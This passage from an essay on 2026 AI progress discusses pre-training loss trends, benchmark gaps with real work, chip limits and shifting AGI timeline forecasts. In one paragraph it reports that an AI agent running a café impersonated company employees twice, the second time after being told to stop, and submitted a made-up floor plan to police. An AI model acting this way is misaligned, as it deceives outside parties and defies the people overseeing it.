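Anthropic seems to have trained Mythos from scratch as its largest model yet. Wiblin repeats a rumour that it had about five times as many parameters as the earlier Opus models. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos brought about six months' worth of progress in three months. Progress then returned to its earlier rate, as one would expect if the extra size had caused a single jump. Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two, as companies obtain enough chips for another large training run. The size is only a rumour and other changes may have contributed, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that larger models had stopped bringing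 improvements. Mythos is expensive to run, though, so the old objection about price still applies.

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence about its own pre-training by releasing the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on its private code. Its staff had discussed this measure of prediction error when they launched GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the decision to publish "took some consideration" because it would help competitors.

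*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

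Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pre-training still worked. But the slow part of the curve covers the same years in which critics claimed that pre-training had stalled. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the critics were right that OpenAI's pre-training was making little progress, but wrong that the method had reached its limit.

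In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The loss data are consistent with that, and gw's explanation includes several increases in the size of OpenAI's runs. But a steep fall in loss doesn't confirm the forecast, because better training data and methods also lower the loss. Tenobrus, who works at METR, suggested that more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

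Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a similar curve for Anthropic, with loss falling over time, and notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

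OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index did not show an equally sharp improvement. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The new data therefore show that pre-training was still improving, but they do not show that each improvement adds as much ability as it once did.

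### The remaining case for longer timelines

Models now did very well on tasks that someone else had defined. OpenAI's GDPval tests them on such tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders had less than a 5% chance of preferring a person's answer to Claude Fable 5's. AI systems did the later grading, and they may have been generous to the model.

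Running a business was much harder. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas, arranged electricity and applied to the police for permission to seat customers outside, using a floor plan it had made up. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them. While seeking an alcohol licence, it twice impersonated Andon Labs employees, the second time after being told to stop. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, but most new cafés fail, so the losses are weaker evidence of the AI's limits than its mistakes are.

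Similar gaps remained in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In September, METR (2026) had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was a substantial step forward on checkable tasks.

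In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their models could complete in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He found that the gap was growing.

A constant gap of 33 times would amount to only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace. A growing gap would be a much better reason to expect a long wait, because progress on benchmarks would become a less and less reliable guide to progress at work. Wiblin had said in July that no available test could show whether the gap was growing or shrinking, and Naam's data cover only a few months at two companies.

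The supply of chips is a separate limit. AI companies have grown quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and staff from other uses. Wiblin expects AI to be using so much of the total supply by 2030 to 2032 that this can't continue, and one further increase in scale might then cost $1 trillion. Progress would probably slow if AI had not begun to improve itself by then. A shortage of chips could also slow self-improvement, since automated researchers would still need them to run experiments.

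Ege Erdil, a researcher and prominent sceptic of short timelines who had once appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode titled *AGI is still 30 years away*, still expected a longer wait than most. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. This was higher than the 15% that Greenblatt had given in August 2025 for the automation of AI research by the same date, even though that is a less demanding event.

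| Who | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research becomes plausible | 2029 or 2030 (January 2026) | 2028 (July 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
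| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | – | By 2030 (November 2026) |
| Erdil | Full automation | – | Median of 2040 (November 2026) |

### Judging the forecasts of 2025

None of this means that the more careful forecasters who lengthened their timelines in 2025 had reasoned badly.

Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast assumed that time horizons would double every 170 days. METR published its 27-hour figure 470 days after GPT-5's release, enough time for 2.8 doublings, or growth of 6.8 times. At that rate, METR's original estimate for GPT-5 would have grown to about 15.5 hours, and its revised estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes to about 24 hours, close to the 27-hour figure. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks again in 2026 and its latest doubling time is well under 170 days. Still, much of his apparent error could come from the measurements available to him.

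The evidence he had in August 2025 also supported a modest revision. He was looking for signs of extremely fast progress, but wrote for Redwood Research that progress was "probably somewhat faster than the historical rate", without any very large jumps. Opus 4.5, Mythos and METR's report on Anthropic didn't exist yet, so he can't be faulted for not considering them. He hadn't ruled out full automation by the start of 2029, giving it a 15% chance.

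Even if that happens, it will be only weak evidence of who reasoned best. If one forecaster gave an event a 15% chance and another gave it 25%, its occurrence favours the second by 25 to 15, or about 1.7 to 1. A single heads is stronger evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair, at 2 to 1. It takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and hardly any of the AGI forecasts made in 2025 had reached their target dates by December 2026.

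Some arguments from 2025 were weak regardless of what happened later. For example, treating GPT-5 as a test of larger training runs would have been a mistake even if Mythos had failed.
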